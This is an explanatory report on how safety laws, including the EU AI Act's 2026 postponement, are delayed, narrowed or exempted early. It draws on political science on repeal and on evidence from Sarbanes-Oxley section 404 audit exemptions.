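# What happens to safety obligations when new technology laws are simplified early

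## What it means to simplify a law early

Early simplification means delaying, narrowing, softening or replacing a law before its main duties apply, or within a few years of their start. Governments do this to safety laws fairly often, usually after companies have argued that the law will make them lose business to foreign competitors. The European Union now has a programme of such changes. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, has proposed about a dozen "omnibus" bills, each amending several existing laws, since February 2025, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*. One of them became law in July 2026 and postponed the main duties of the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, before those duties had applied.

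Lawmakers who simplify a law usually promise that nobody will be less safe. In the preamble to the European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators wrote that they were easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights". Older laws on cars, railways, banks and chemicals offer decades of evidence on whether such promises hold. That evidence is relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually identify by the computing power used in training. Most safety duties on the developers of these models are new, and lawmakers have already begun to amend the laws that contain them.

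### From the vote to the first fine

A law is enacted when it is voted through and signed. It enters into force later, often within weeks, and is then part of the law, though it may not yet oblige anyone to do anything. Each duty binds only from its application date, which can be years later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under its original timetable, reproduced in *Article 113* on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the bans on certain practices applied from February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside already regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. Even specialists confuse entry into force with application. Agence Europe's news report *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* said the Act came into force on 2 August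 2025, which was the day one group of its duties began to apply.

Standards organisations and governments also have much to do before a law's application date. A safety law usually states its requirements in general words, and engineers turn these into tests and thresholds. In the EU, the Commission asks an official standards organisation to write a technical document called a harmonised standard, and manufacturers who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) describe how this works for consumer goods. Following the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer who doesn't must show precisely how it dealt with each risk. Governments must also appoint a regulator and, where the law requires outside testing, authorise organisations (called notified bodies in EU law) to do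 it.

Penalties take effect last, sometimes well after the duties they enforce. Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise a breach until August 2026, as Agence Europe noted.

A law can be cut back at each of these points, sometimes without a vote. The legislature can rewrite the text or move the application date. A government can leave the regulator unstaffed, and a regulator can decline to fine anyone. If a standards committee finishes late, firms have a duty but no agreed way of meeting it, and this becomes an argument for delaying the law. The European Union gave this reason in 2026, when it said that standards and national authorities were both behind schedule, which put the effective start of the high-risk rules in doubt and threatened to raise their cost.

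### Six forms

A *delay* changes the date when a law's duties start to apply. If an amendment delays the duties but leaves them as written, it is called a "stop-the-clock" amendment. The 2026 amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

*Narrower scope* keeps the duty but applies it to fewer products or firms. The same amendment redefined "safety component" so that AI that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count as performing a safety function.

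A *weaker duty* applies to the same people but requires less of them. The European Union used to require firms to ensure that their staff understood the AI systems they worked with. It now requires firms to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and has added that they need not guarantee any particular level of it.

*Enforcement forbearance* is a regulator's choice not to enforce a duty that is legally in force. An example from outside safety law is the US Treasury's treatment of the Corporate Transparency Act, which requires companies in the United States to report who owns them. On 2 March 2025, the Treasury announced that it would not fine American citizens or domestic companies under the Act, either at the existing deadlines or after a planned rule change. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *Treasury Department Announces Suspension of Enforcement of Corporate Transparency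 Act* (2025) reproduces the wording of the announcement.

*Transfer to another law* moves the duty to a different statute. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to AI in machinery, which now falls under the EU's machinery regulation instead. The Commission must add matching requirements to that regulation, to apply by August 2028. Until it does, those requirements are planned but not yet law.

*Repeal and replacement* removes a whole law and puts another in its place. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the Data Governance Act, a 2022 law on data sharing, and move its duties to the later Data Act. Even a duty that is copied faithfully can work differently in its new law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the move would put different authorities in charge and change how firms notify them.

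One form of simplification can turn into another. On 27 February 2025 the Treasury's financial crimes unit said only that it would not fine companies for missing a deadline in March. Three days later the department was planning to narrow the ownership reporting rule to foreign companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Ends Ownership Reporting Enforcement for Some US Firms* (2025). A short pause in enforcement had become a permanent exemption for every domestic company. Official labels are therefore a poor guide to what an amendment does. The 2026 changes to the AI Act became known mainly as a delay, but they also contain a narrower definition, a weaker duty and a transfer.

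### How a short delay becomes a long exemption

Most new safety laws exempt products that are already on the market when a duty begins to apply. This is called grandfathering, and there is a decent reason for it, since a maker cannot easily redesign what it has already sold. But it also means that postponing the application date increases the number of exempt products.

In an invented example, a law requires delivery robots to carry an emergency brake tested by an outside laboratory, starting on 1 January 2030. Shortly before that day, the legislature postpones the requirement by 16 months, to 1 May 2031. In March 2030, a company launches a robot without the tested brake and sells 1,000 a month for five years, 60,000 in all. Under the original date, all of them would have needed the brake.

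After the delay, which robots are exempt depends on what the law treats as already on the market. If the law applies to each robot separately, the 14,000 sold before May 2031 are exempt and the other 46,000 are not. If it applies to the model as a whole, the first sale in March 2030 exempts all 60,000, provided the company leaves the design unchanged. In that case, a 16-month postponement means that robots without a tested brake are still leaving the factory in early 2035.

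EU product law normally treats each unit separately. The European Commission tells businesses that they must determine the moment of placing on the market "at the level of every specific unit of the product". For high-risk AI, the European Union instead goes by type and model. Once a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the application date, it can put further units of the same type and model on the market with no additional requirements, as long as the design stays the same. If the design changes significantly, the full set of duties applies.

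An exemption that lasts only while a product's design is unchanged is hard to apply to software, which developers revise all the time. The AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that have already passed their assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" to such a system legally creates a new one, which needs a new assessment. How long a grandfathered product stays exempt will depend on which changes regulators count as a new design. The exemption also gives the product's maker a reason to keep an old design, even when a change would make it safer.

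Legislators can limit the damage by giving the exemption an end date. For example, they gave suppliers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before August 2025 until 2027 to comply.

### The argument from competitiveness

The case for simplifying laws early starts from Europe's need for growth. Europe's labour force is shrinking, so it has to raise productivity through innovation and better use of technology. CERRE's *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) describes this diagnosis as increasingly accepted. Regulation hinders this because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A firm of twenty people needs roughly the same legal analysis as a firm of twenty thousand, so the burden falls hardest on the young companies that Europe most wants to keep. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, made this argument in the 2024 report on competitiveness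 that set off the EU's simplification drive. The report counted around 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks.

A year later, in a speech printed in geopolitique.eu's *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi said that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20% compared with American ones. He had few objections to the parts of the AI Act that already applied, but he wanted the high-risk stage paused "until we better understand the drawbacks" and enforcement based on assessing models after the fact.

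The argument is most persuasive on timing. If no standard exists when a duty takes effect, a firm has to guess what compliance requires, build to that guess, and perhaps rebuild when the standard appears. The public gains little in the meantime, because the regulator has no agreed way to judge compliance either. Waiting a year or two may then save a lot of money with little loss of safety. In July 2025, chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop" on the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). The argument can also be made on safety grounds. A rule that legislators write before anyone understands a technology may require the wrong precautions, and firms will then spend money on those instead of better ones.

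It is less certain how much growth a cut delivers. Marcelin (2025), in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cautions that simpler digital laws may not be enough to boost innovation. Draghi's 20% figure measures a cost of privacy law, not the cost of a safety duty or the accidents it prevents. Rewriting laws is also a burden in itself. Stan reports that by mid-2026, firms that had asked for simplification were complaining that the process was slow, costly and complicated.

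Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, delay was the wrong remedy because it leaves a bad rule in place and only gives everyone more time to comply.

### Judging what happened afterwards

To judge an early simplification, one needs to know whether the safety obligation survived, whether anyone enforced it, and whether incidents occurred later that the obligation would have prevented.

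Readers can mostly tell whether a safety duty survived by comparing the text that finally applied with the text the legislature enacted. Often the duty survived in part. Inspections, fines and product withdrawals are evidence of enforcement, but a regulator's empty record is ambiguous, since it can mean that every firm complied or that nobody checked.

Incidents are much harder to attribute to a delay. An accident counts against a delay only if the original duty would have been in force that day and would have covered the product involved, which grandfathering often prevents. The firm would also have had to comply, and its compliance would have had to prevent the accident. American investigators have been able to work through these steps for train control, which brakes a train automatically when the driver fails to, but few technologies leave such clear evidence.

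Nobody can observe what would have happened had legislators left the law as enacted. A law that they postponed because its standards were late would probably have started badly, so estimates of the change's effect should not assume full compliance from the first day. Simply comparing accidents before and after the change does not help much, because accident rates rise and fall for many other reasons.

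Relying on inquiry reports also distorts the record. Suppose that legislatures delay 100 safety rules, and that in five cases a disaster follows which the rule would have prevented. Each of the five disasters leads to an inquiry report that mentions the delay, but nobody investigates the other 95 cases. A researcher who collects cases from inquiry reports will find a disaster every time, although the true rate is one in twenty. Starting from a list of delayed rules and then looking for accidents avoids this error, but it takes far more work. Inquiry reports can also lead researchers to underestimate harm. Harm spread thinly over many people, such as illness from polluted air, rarely gets an inquiry, so a delay can look harmless when it was not.

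Some rules deserve to be cut. If a duty would not have prevented any harm, removing it does not reduce safety and saves firms whatever they were spending on it. Legislators who are good at finding useless rules will therefore build up a long record of harmless cuts, but that record would not be evidence that they could safely cut a useful rule.

A comparison group can partly supply the missing counterfactual. For example, a legislature might exempt small firms from a duty but keep it for larger ones. If incidents then rise from 10 to 14 per thousand among exempt firms and from 8 to 9 among covered firms, the rise of 4 overstates the effect of the exemption, because incidents also rose where the duty still applied. Subtracting the covered firms' rise of 1 gives an estimate of 3 per thousand. This estimate is sound only if incidents in both groups would have changed by the same amount without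 the exemption, which is more plausible for firms just above and just below the size limit than for a corner shop and a multinational.

Under technology laws, it is seldom possible to compare exempt firms with similar firms that must still comply. A postponement usually reaches every firm at once, and frontier AI has only a handful of developers and a short history of incidents. The comparison is easier under audit and banking rules, because legislators set exemptions by company size and left thousands of similar firms on either side of the threshold. Some of the best evidence on early simplification therefore comes from finance. An auditor checking a small company's controls and a developer testing a model for dangerous abilities are both looking for faults that their client or employer might prefer not to find. But misstated accounts are a different kind of harm from a crash or a cyberattack,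 and evidence on physical accidents has to come from cars, trains and chemical plants.

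## Why new laws are easy to cut and what delay does to compliance: theory and statistics

A safety law usually costs money before it prevents any accidents. The firms it covers must redesign products and pay for tests by a fixed date, and they can roughly estimate the cost. The people it protects get a slightly lower risk of injury over many years, and most will never know that the law helped. Political scientists have long thought that this imbalance makes new laws easy to cut, and some have tested related ideas on decades of American legislation. Economists have studied how firms behave when they suspect that a deadline will move.

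### Costs now, benefits later

Suppose a safety rule costs five manufacturers €20 million each and saves ten million people €30 each in injuries avoided. The rule is worth having, since it costs €100 million and saves €300 million, but each manufacturer has far more at stake than each person who benefits. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the larger group tends to lose such contests. If the rule survives, people get their €30 whether or not they campaigned for it, so nearly all of them leave the campaigning to others. Five manufacturers can easily split the cost of a lobbyist, and they will notice if one of them doesn't pay.

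James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, used this contrast to classify policies by whether their costs fall on a few people or many, and whether their benefits do. Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching handout, illustrates the four combinations. Federal spending on rivers and harbours helps a few places at everybody's expense, which Wilson called "client politics". When Congress closes a tax loophole, a few taxpayers lose a lot and everyone else gains a little. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics", because somebody has to rouse a public that has not organised itself. Most safety laws are of this type.

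Gustavsson (1980) makes clear in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* that Wilson was classifying changes in policy, so passing a safety law and postponing it count as separate changes. A postponement gives a large benefit to a few firms and spreads a small extra risk over everyone else, which makes it client politics. It needs no crisis or campaigner, and few people notice it. A coalition that won a difficult fight to pass a law can therefore easily lose a later dispute over when the law applies.

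The classification is useful for sorting cases, but it is weak evidence on its own. Wilson applied it in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), which contains studies of nine regulatory programmes. DeLong's review of the book, *Models of Regulation*, noted Wilson's admission that the agencies were chosen by no particular method. Read strictly, the theory also predicts that almost no safety law would pass, yet many do, often after a disaster has held the public's attention for a few months.

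Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* describes what can happen when that attention fades, using the example of the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law that Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crash. In the first three months of 2011, 488 companies, trade associations and other groups reported lobbying on it. By September 2013, regulators had missed 61% of the 280 deadlines that had passed for writing the Act's detailed rules. Republicans in Congress had also refused to raise the regulators' budgets by much, which weakened enforcement in a way that voters could hardly see. Lobbying was probably not the only reason for the missed deadlines, since the Act ran to 2,300 pages and divided the work among agencies with competing missions.

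### How a law acquires defenders

Some laws become harder to cut as they age because they change the politics around them, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Paul Pierson set out its main forms in a 1993 essay. A law distributes money and access to power, and it also changes how people see themselves and what they expect from the government. For example, pensioners who receive a monthly payment become a group that votes to protect it.

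Feedback depends heavily on timing. The American Social Security Act of 1935 imposed a payroll tax from 1937 but scheduled the first retirement benefits for 1942. Workers were paying for a scheme that gave pensioners nothing, while a rival programme of means-tested assistance was already paying benefits. Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and made them more generous. Patashnik and Zelizer count this change among the reasons the programme survived.

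Congress had less success with the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988, which added drug coverage to public health insurance for the elderly. Better-off pensioners were to pay for much of it, with the richest paying up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would owe $800. Support collapsed, even among the poorer pensioners who had most to gain. Congress had passed the Act by a large majority but repealed it about a year later.

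A safety law does not pay anyone a regular benefit, so its most likely defenders are organisations that have spent money expecting it to last. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), a study of what happened to six American reforms after they passed, found that the lasting ones broke up the old arrangement of interests. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition. Airlines then merged, reorganised or went out of business, and few of the survivors had any reason to want the old system back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many loopholes but left the process for passing tax bills as it was, and the loopholes returned. *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman's 2008 review of the book, observed that most of the six reforms had eroded. Six selected cases cannot establish a failure rate, and airline deregulation removed rules on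 business, whereas safety laws add them.

The same reasoning can apply to safety duties. A manufacturer that has bought test equipment would like its rivals to have to buy it too, and laboratories and auditors earn fees from the tests. These interests form when firms start to comply, so a legislature that postpones a duty before it applies also delays the support these groups would give it. The delay may even turn firms that prepared on time against the law, because they have spent money that their competitors saved.

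However, firms that spend money on complying with a law may still oppose it. Banks spent huge sums on complying with Dodd-Frank and kept lobbying against it. Patashnik and Zelizer thought the banks wanted a weaker law, with looser limits on their riskiest investments and enough supervision to reassure the public. A law with scattered beneficiaries can also last. The Clean Air Act has survived for decades, which Patashnik and Zelizer attributed to the institutions and service providers that such laws sometimes create.

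### What repeal and amendment counts show

The theory implies that Congress should cut young laws more often than old ones. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) examined this using every domestic programme that the US government set up between 1971 and 2003, and recorded separately whether Congress ended a programme or restructured it. Both were common. Patashnik summarised the results in a Niskanen Center interview: in each of a programme's first ten years, there was a 4 to 5% chance that Congress would alter or end it, including a 1% chance of ending it outright. At those rates, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would change or disappear within a decade. Programmes that got through the first ten years or so were much more likely to continue unaltered.

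The political scientist Jordan Ragusa ran a similar study of major laws, described in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010). Ragusa took an established list of landmark American laws from 1951 to 2006 and used a legal database to find when Congress first repealed any part of each one. Ragusa then used survival analysis to estimate the chance of repeal in each period for the laws that were still intact. That chance rose for about ten years and then fell steadily. At its peak it was about 13% per two-year Congress, according to Good Authority, a political science site, and after 40 years it was perhaps 3%.

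Both studies found that risk is concentrated in the first decade, but Ragusa's figures do not show that laws are most vulnerable straight after the vote. One likely reason is that repeal usually has to wait for a change of power. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) examined more than 130 years of major repeals and found that they spike when the majority party is united and has just returned from a long spell in the minority, as the Republicans had after the 1994 elections. An early postponement often has a different cause. The majority that passed the law may still be in office but have been persuaded to delay it by the firms that have to comply.

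Falling risk after ten years may be evidence of policy feedback, but sorting could also explain part of the fall. In a hypothetical set of 100 laws whose strength never changes, half are fragile, with a 20% chance of repeal in each Congress, and half are sturdy, with a 2% chance. The average risk starts at 11%. After five Congresses, most of the fragile laws have been repealed and the average risk among the remaining laws is about 7%, even though no law has become safer. Statisticians can adjust for differences they can measure, but a law's initial fragility is hard to measure.

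The best predictor of a law's survival is who holds power later. Berry and colleagues found that a Congress was most likely to cut or end programmes when its party balance differed sharply from that of the Congress that created them. Ragusa estimated in 2010 that divided government after enactment lowered the risk of repeal by 25%, and that the enacting party's control of at least one chamber lowered it by 20%. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation*, which covers repeals from 1877 to 2012, finds that repeals become rarer as the House and Senate move further apart.

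Studies conflict on how the political conditions under which a law passes affect whether it lasts. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend major laws passed under divided government or by two chambers that disagreed. They argued that a strong, unified coalition can write a law in a way that protects it from later changes. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government lasted longer, at least over a long enough study period. The results may differ because the two studies counted different events. A law full of compromises may need frequent adjustment but have few opponents who want to repeal it. Consistent with this, Patashnik cited in the interview a finding by Ragusa and Birkhead that, among laws passed with the same number of votes, those with support from both parties were less likely to be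 repealed.

None of these counts measured safety. Ragusa's study counted the loss of any provision, however minor, as a repeal. Ragusa used the model to estimate a 52% to 69% chance that a coming Congress would repeal some part of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. LegBranch cautions that most of this chance came from the law's size, which Ragusa guessed at 1,300 provisions. In 2011 Congress did repeal one provision, which required businesses to file tax forms for suppliers they paid more than $600. In 2017 it cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0, which made one of the law's central duties unenforceable. A count of formal repeals could miss this change because the duty itself stayed in the law.

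Amendment counts have the opposite problem, since they include many changes that do not weaken a law. Cross (2025), in *The Amended Statute*, found that federal statutes now undergo more than 8,000 amendments a year. Many correct a reference or update a sum of money, and others strengthen the law. Maltzman and Shipan also say in their abstract that a changed law may have become stronger or weaker, so their results on durability do not measure weakening.

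Repeal rates may also understate how easily a legislature can postpone a duty. Ragusa's *Undoing Past Policies* explains that repeal leaves little to bargain over, because the alternative to the present law is the law that came before it. Over 60 years of bills in Congress, repeal bills were the least likely of five types to pass. By contrast, legislators who disagree about a deadline can settle on six months or two years, and can add an exemption to win a few more votes. The studies did not separately count such postponements or regulators' decisions to stop enforcing. They also cover only the United States, and mostly measure laws and spending programmes of every kind.

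### Preparing for a deadline that may move

A change in a law can affect firms' behaviour before legislators vote on it. Suppose preparing for a safety rule costs a firm €10 million. If the firm waits and the rule applies on time, rushing the work and losing sales while it catches up cost it €16 million in total. If it waits and the government postpones the rule, it pays nothing.

Let *p* be the chance of postponement. Preparing costs 10 either way, and waiting costs 16 × (1 − *p*) on average, so preparing is cheaper only if *p* is below 37.5%. A firm that puts the chance at 25% expects waiting to cost 12 and will prepare. At 50%, it expects waiting to cost 8 and will wait. If a trade association persuades its members that the chance has risen from 25% to 50%, waiting becomes their best decision even though the law hasn't changed.

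Economists would call the firm's position an option. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed that waiting has value when an investor cannot recover the money once it is spent and will soon know more. The investor should invest only if the project is worth enough to cover both its cost and the value of the option to wait. In the example, the firm that waits risks an extra 6 for a chance to save 10.

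These numbers are based on the assumption that postponement removes the cost entirely, which makes waiting look cheaper than it is. A stop-the-clock amendment delays the duty but doesn't remove it. If the firm expects to pay 8 at the later date, because tools and standards will have improved by then, waiting costs 16 − 8*p*, and it is cheaper than preparing only if the chance of postponement is above 75%. Firms are much more likely to wait if they expect one delay to lead to another or to a softer rule. A legislature that intends to keep its new date therefore has to convince firms that it will, which gets harder each time it moves the date.

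The average cost of being late also depends on enforcement. If the regulator is likely to excuse half the firms that miss the deadline, and those firms pay nothing, that cost falls from 16 to 8. Waiting is then cheaper than preparing, even if everyone is sure the date will hold.

Governments find it hard to solve this by promising to be strict. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem, called time inconsistency, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The best plan to announce in advance may no longer be the best one when it is time to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences. But people know that once they have built there, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build.

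A compliance deadline can unravel in the same way:

1. The legislature announces a date and says that it will not move.
2. Firms suspect that it will, and some put off their preparations.
3. Shortly before the date, a survey finds that few firms are ready.
4. Enforcing the law would now take useful products off the market, so the legislature postpones it.
5. Firms that waited have saved money, and they expect the next deadline to move as well.

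Firms are unprepared partly because they expect a postponement, and their low readiness then becomes the argument for postponing. If firms instead expect their competitors to be ready, they will expect the deadline to hold and will prepare, and the legislature will have no reason to move it. The same law can therefore end in widespread readiness or in postponement, depending on what firms believe about one another.

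Low readiness does not prove that firms were gambling on a delay. American railways were far behind on automatic train control before a 2015 deadline, and European legislators have repeatedly postponed some product rules, but firms can also fall behind for reasons outside their control, such as a late standard. A survey that counts only the firms that have finished cannot distinguish these cases. Legislators would learn more if the survey also recorded how much each firm had done of the work that did not depend on the missing standard. They could then give more time to firms that had made a real start, instead of moving the date for everyone.

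Legislators sometimes try to bind their successors by writing procedures into a law that make it hard to undo. The Affordable Care Act, for example, set up a board to limit the growth of spending on Medicare, the public health insurance for the elderly. The board's recommendations were to take effect unless Congress passed a different plan to save money. The board had not met by late 2013, and Congress later abolished it. Patashnik and Zelizer consider such procedures useful but limited, because a later majority can repeal them.

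### The case for revising laws early

If a government never changed its plans, it could not correct its mistakes. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to control while it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called Collingridge's dilemma. The book gives the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. A strict law based on the commission's findings would have dealt with dust but done little about crashes.

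The statistics on repeal strengthen this argument. If a law becomes hard to change after about ten years, the best time to correct it is in its first few years. Feedback protects bad rules as well as good ones, because a laboratory that earns fees from a test will defend it whether or not the test is useful. Patashnik and Zelizer themselves describe new policies as trial and error, and say many of them fail. Early amendments made Social Security stronger, so a legislature that refused all early changes would have blocked those improvements too. The case for quick correction is stronger still when the technology changes every few months.

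But Collingridge's dilemma is also a reason not to delay. Each year of delay lets the technology spread, and under grandfathering, products sold in the meantime may be permanently exempt. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For a safety duty, this means comparing the harm from a rule that is too strict with the harm from one that is too loose. A legislature can correct either rule later, but it cannot bring back a small firm that the strict rule put out of business or undo injuries that the loose rule failed to prevent. The comparison will have different results for a paperwork requirement and for a test that might prevent a large accident.

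The timing of a revision also affects how much a legislature can learn. Once a duty has applied for two years, officials can see what it cost, which firms struggled and what the tests uncovered. A legislature that postpones the duty before it takes effect will learn about missing standards and unprepared regulators, but little about whether the duty works. It can still learn about the technology from research, accidents and countries whose rules are already in force. A pilot with a few firms would add direct experience at a lower cost than applying the duty to all of them. Learning is therefore a better reason for a pilot, or for an amendment after some experience, than for a general postponement.

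Legislatures can plan for revision when they write the law. A review clause requires the government to examine the law by a certain date while the duties continue. A sunset clause ends the law, or part of it, on a certain date unless the legislature renews it. This forces the legislature to decide again, which helps remove rules that nobody would still defend. It also means the law's supporters must win a second vote, perhaps after the public has lost interest. In the Niskanen Center interview, Patashnik advised giving short terms to programmes that will quickly win organised support, such as dental care for pensioners. He advised making programmes with scattered beneficiaries as permanent as possible, with terms of at least a decade. Most safety duties have scattered beneficiaries, so by this reasoning a review clause suits them better than a sunset.

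Neither device ensures that legislators will follow the evidence. Ragusa found little sign that American repeals came from efforts to fix defective laws; party unity and a recent return to power explained them much better. This finding covers only repeals, and legislators may fix laws more often by amending them. A review date can also reduce compliance if firms expect the review only to loosen the duty, because it gives them another reason to wait. They have less reason to wait if the review can also tighten the duty and the duty stays in force until the legislature has voted.

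## Comparing exempted and covered firms: audit and banking rules

American financial law sets many duties by company size, which gives researchers a comparison group that most technology laws don't provide. The best-studied example is an audit duty that regulators kept postponing for small companies until Congress exempted them. A later change to banking law affected far fewer firms, including Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023.

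### What a size threshold can show

Suppose a rule applies to companies worth at least $75 million. A company worth $74 million is much like one worth $76 million, and a small change in share price can move either across the threshold. If accounting errors decline gradually with company size but drop suddenly at $75 million, the rule is the most likely reason for the drop.

Economists call this method regression discontinuity. They fit one line to the results for companies below the threshold and another to those for companies above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the threshold. If the line for companies below the threshold reaches an error rate of 9% at $75 million and the line for companies above it starts at 7%, the estimated effect of the rule is two percentage points.

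The estimate is sound only if companies can't choose which side of the threshold they fall on and nothing else changes there. Both conditions can fail. For example, American companies above $75 million have had to file their annual reports sooner than smaller ones, so a difference between companies just above and just below that size may partly reflect the earlier deadline. Even a sound estimate covers only companies near the threshold, and the rule may affect a company a hundred times larger differently.

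### How a postponement became an exemption

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 of the Act concerns internal controls, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having a second person approve large payments. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year, and section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to test them and give an opinion. Neither the managers nor the auditor may call the controls effective if there is a "material weakness", a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts.

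The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, applied both duties from November 2004 to companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of at least $75 million. Smaller companies were to follow in April 2005. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013), a study by Congress's audit office, reports that the SEC postponed their audit duty several times, eventually to June 2010, because of concerns about cost and about whether managers and auditors were ready. On 21 July 2010, about five weeks after the last of these dates, the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted the smaller companies. About 5,500 companies, or 61% of all public companies, were exempted, and none ever had to comply with section 404(b).

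The exempted firms still had to comply with section 404(a), which applied to them from December 2007. Congress therefore kept the requirement that managers assess their own controls but removed the independent check on their conclusions.

Competitiveness was a large part of the argument. Palmrose (2010) recalled constantly hearing, while at the SEC, that section 404 "put U.S. businesses at a competitive disadvantage". The costs were real, but in 2007 regulators found a way to lower them without exempting anyone, by telling auditors to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause a significant error. The SEC found in 2009 that the average cost of the auditor's opinion had then fallen from about $821,000 to $584,000. In 2011 its staff examined the question again for companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million, and did not recommend exempting them.

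Very few small companies prepared early. In 2008, 256 of them voluntarily paid for the auditor's opinion. The number rose to 435 in 2009, as the 2010 deadline approached, but this was only 6.9% of the companies due to be covered. The exemption then meant that companies that had waited never had to pay, and by 2011 the number paying voluntarily had fallen to 299.

Congress and the SEC kept widening the exemption. In 2012 the JOBS Act, which was meant to encourage companies to go public, exempted newly listed companies for up to five years if their annual revenue was below $1 billion. In 2020 the SEC also exempted companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million. Many biotechnology firms qualify because they spend years developing a drug before they sell anything.

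### What the duty cost

*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) uses the $75 million threshold to compare companies that had to comply in 2004 with similar companies that did not. Some companies might have shrunk deliberately to escape the audit duty, so Iliev also sorted them by their float in 2002, before they knew the duty would depend on it. Compliance roughly doubled audit fees for companies near the threshold. It also made them report profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended. Overall, it lowered the market value of small companies, which suggests investors thought the costs outweighed the benefits.

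This is good evidence that the duty was expensive for small companies at the start. But Iliev measured its effects in the first years, when companies were building controls for the first time and auditors were still using the more demanding 2004 standard. Share prices also don't reflect any benefit to people who don't own the company's shares, such as its lenders or investors in other companies who can trust published accounts a little more.

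More recent estimates of the cost are lower. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change, and by another $47,000 the year after. The sample was too small to represent all public companies, and audit fees don't include the time staff spend on compliance. One biotechnology firm expected that losing its exemption would double its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

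### Staying below the line

The exemption also changed how companies behaved. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies kept their float below $75 million while the SEC was postponing the duty. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. They also published more bad news, which tends to hold down the share price.

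Companies gave up growth to avoid the audit duty, which critics can read as proof of its burden, but staying small was worthwhile only because of the exemption. If the SEC had applied the duty to every company in 2005, none could have avoided it by shrinking. The SEC could also have reduced the incentive by increasing the duty gradually with company size instead of imposing all of it at $75 million.

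The SEC made avoidance easier by measuring float using a company's share price on a single day each year, the last business day of the second quarter. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found that companies near the threshold temporarily reduced their market value in that quarter, while the value of comparison companies rose. Some did this by understating their earnings. Companies with more powerful chief executives were more likely to avoid the duty this way, so some exempted companies probably had a particular need for an outside check.

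This behaviour also weakens studies that use the threshold. If companies with something to hide gather just below $75 million, errors will be more common there even if the audit duty prevents none. Sorting companies by an earlier float, as Iliev did, is one way to avoid this problem.

### Whether accounts became less reliable

A company that finds a significant error in its published accounts must correct it in a restatement. Restatements are accounting's closest equivalent to accident records. GAO counted 6,436 of them between 2005 and 2011. In every year except 2005, a higher share of exempt companies than of covered companies had to restate. The overall difference was modest. Exempt companies made up 60% of all companies and almost 64% of those that restated, so an exempt company was nearly a fifth more likely to restate than a covered one.

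GAO did not compare companies just above and just below the threshold, so the difference may come from size. Small companies have fewer accountants and would probably make more mistakes under any rule. Two other comparisons in the same study come closer to isolating the auditor's contribution:

- Among companies whose managers said their controls were effective, those without an auditor's opinion had a restatement rate 46% higher than those with one. Audit Analytics, a data company, made this calculation in 2009.
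- Among exempt companies, an average of 7.5% of those that paid for the opinion voluntarily had to restate each year, against 8.9% of the others.

The first result suggests that managers' assurances are more reliable when someone checks them, although it too mixes large companies with small ones. The second compares companies under the same rules, but those that volunteered may already have been better run.

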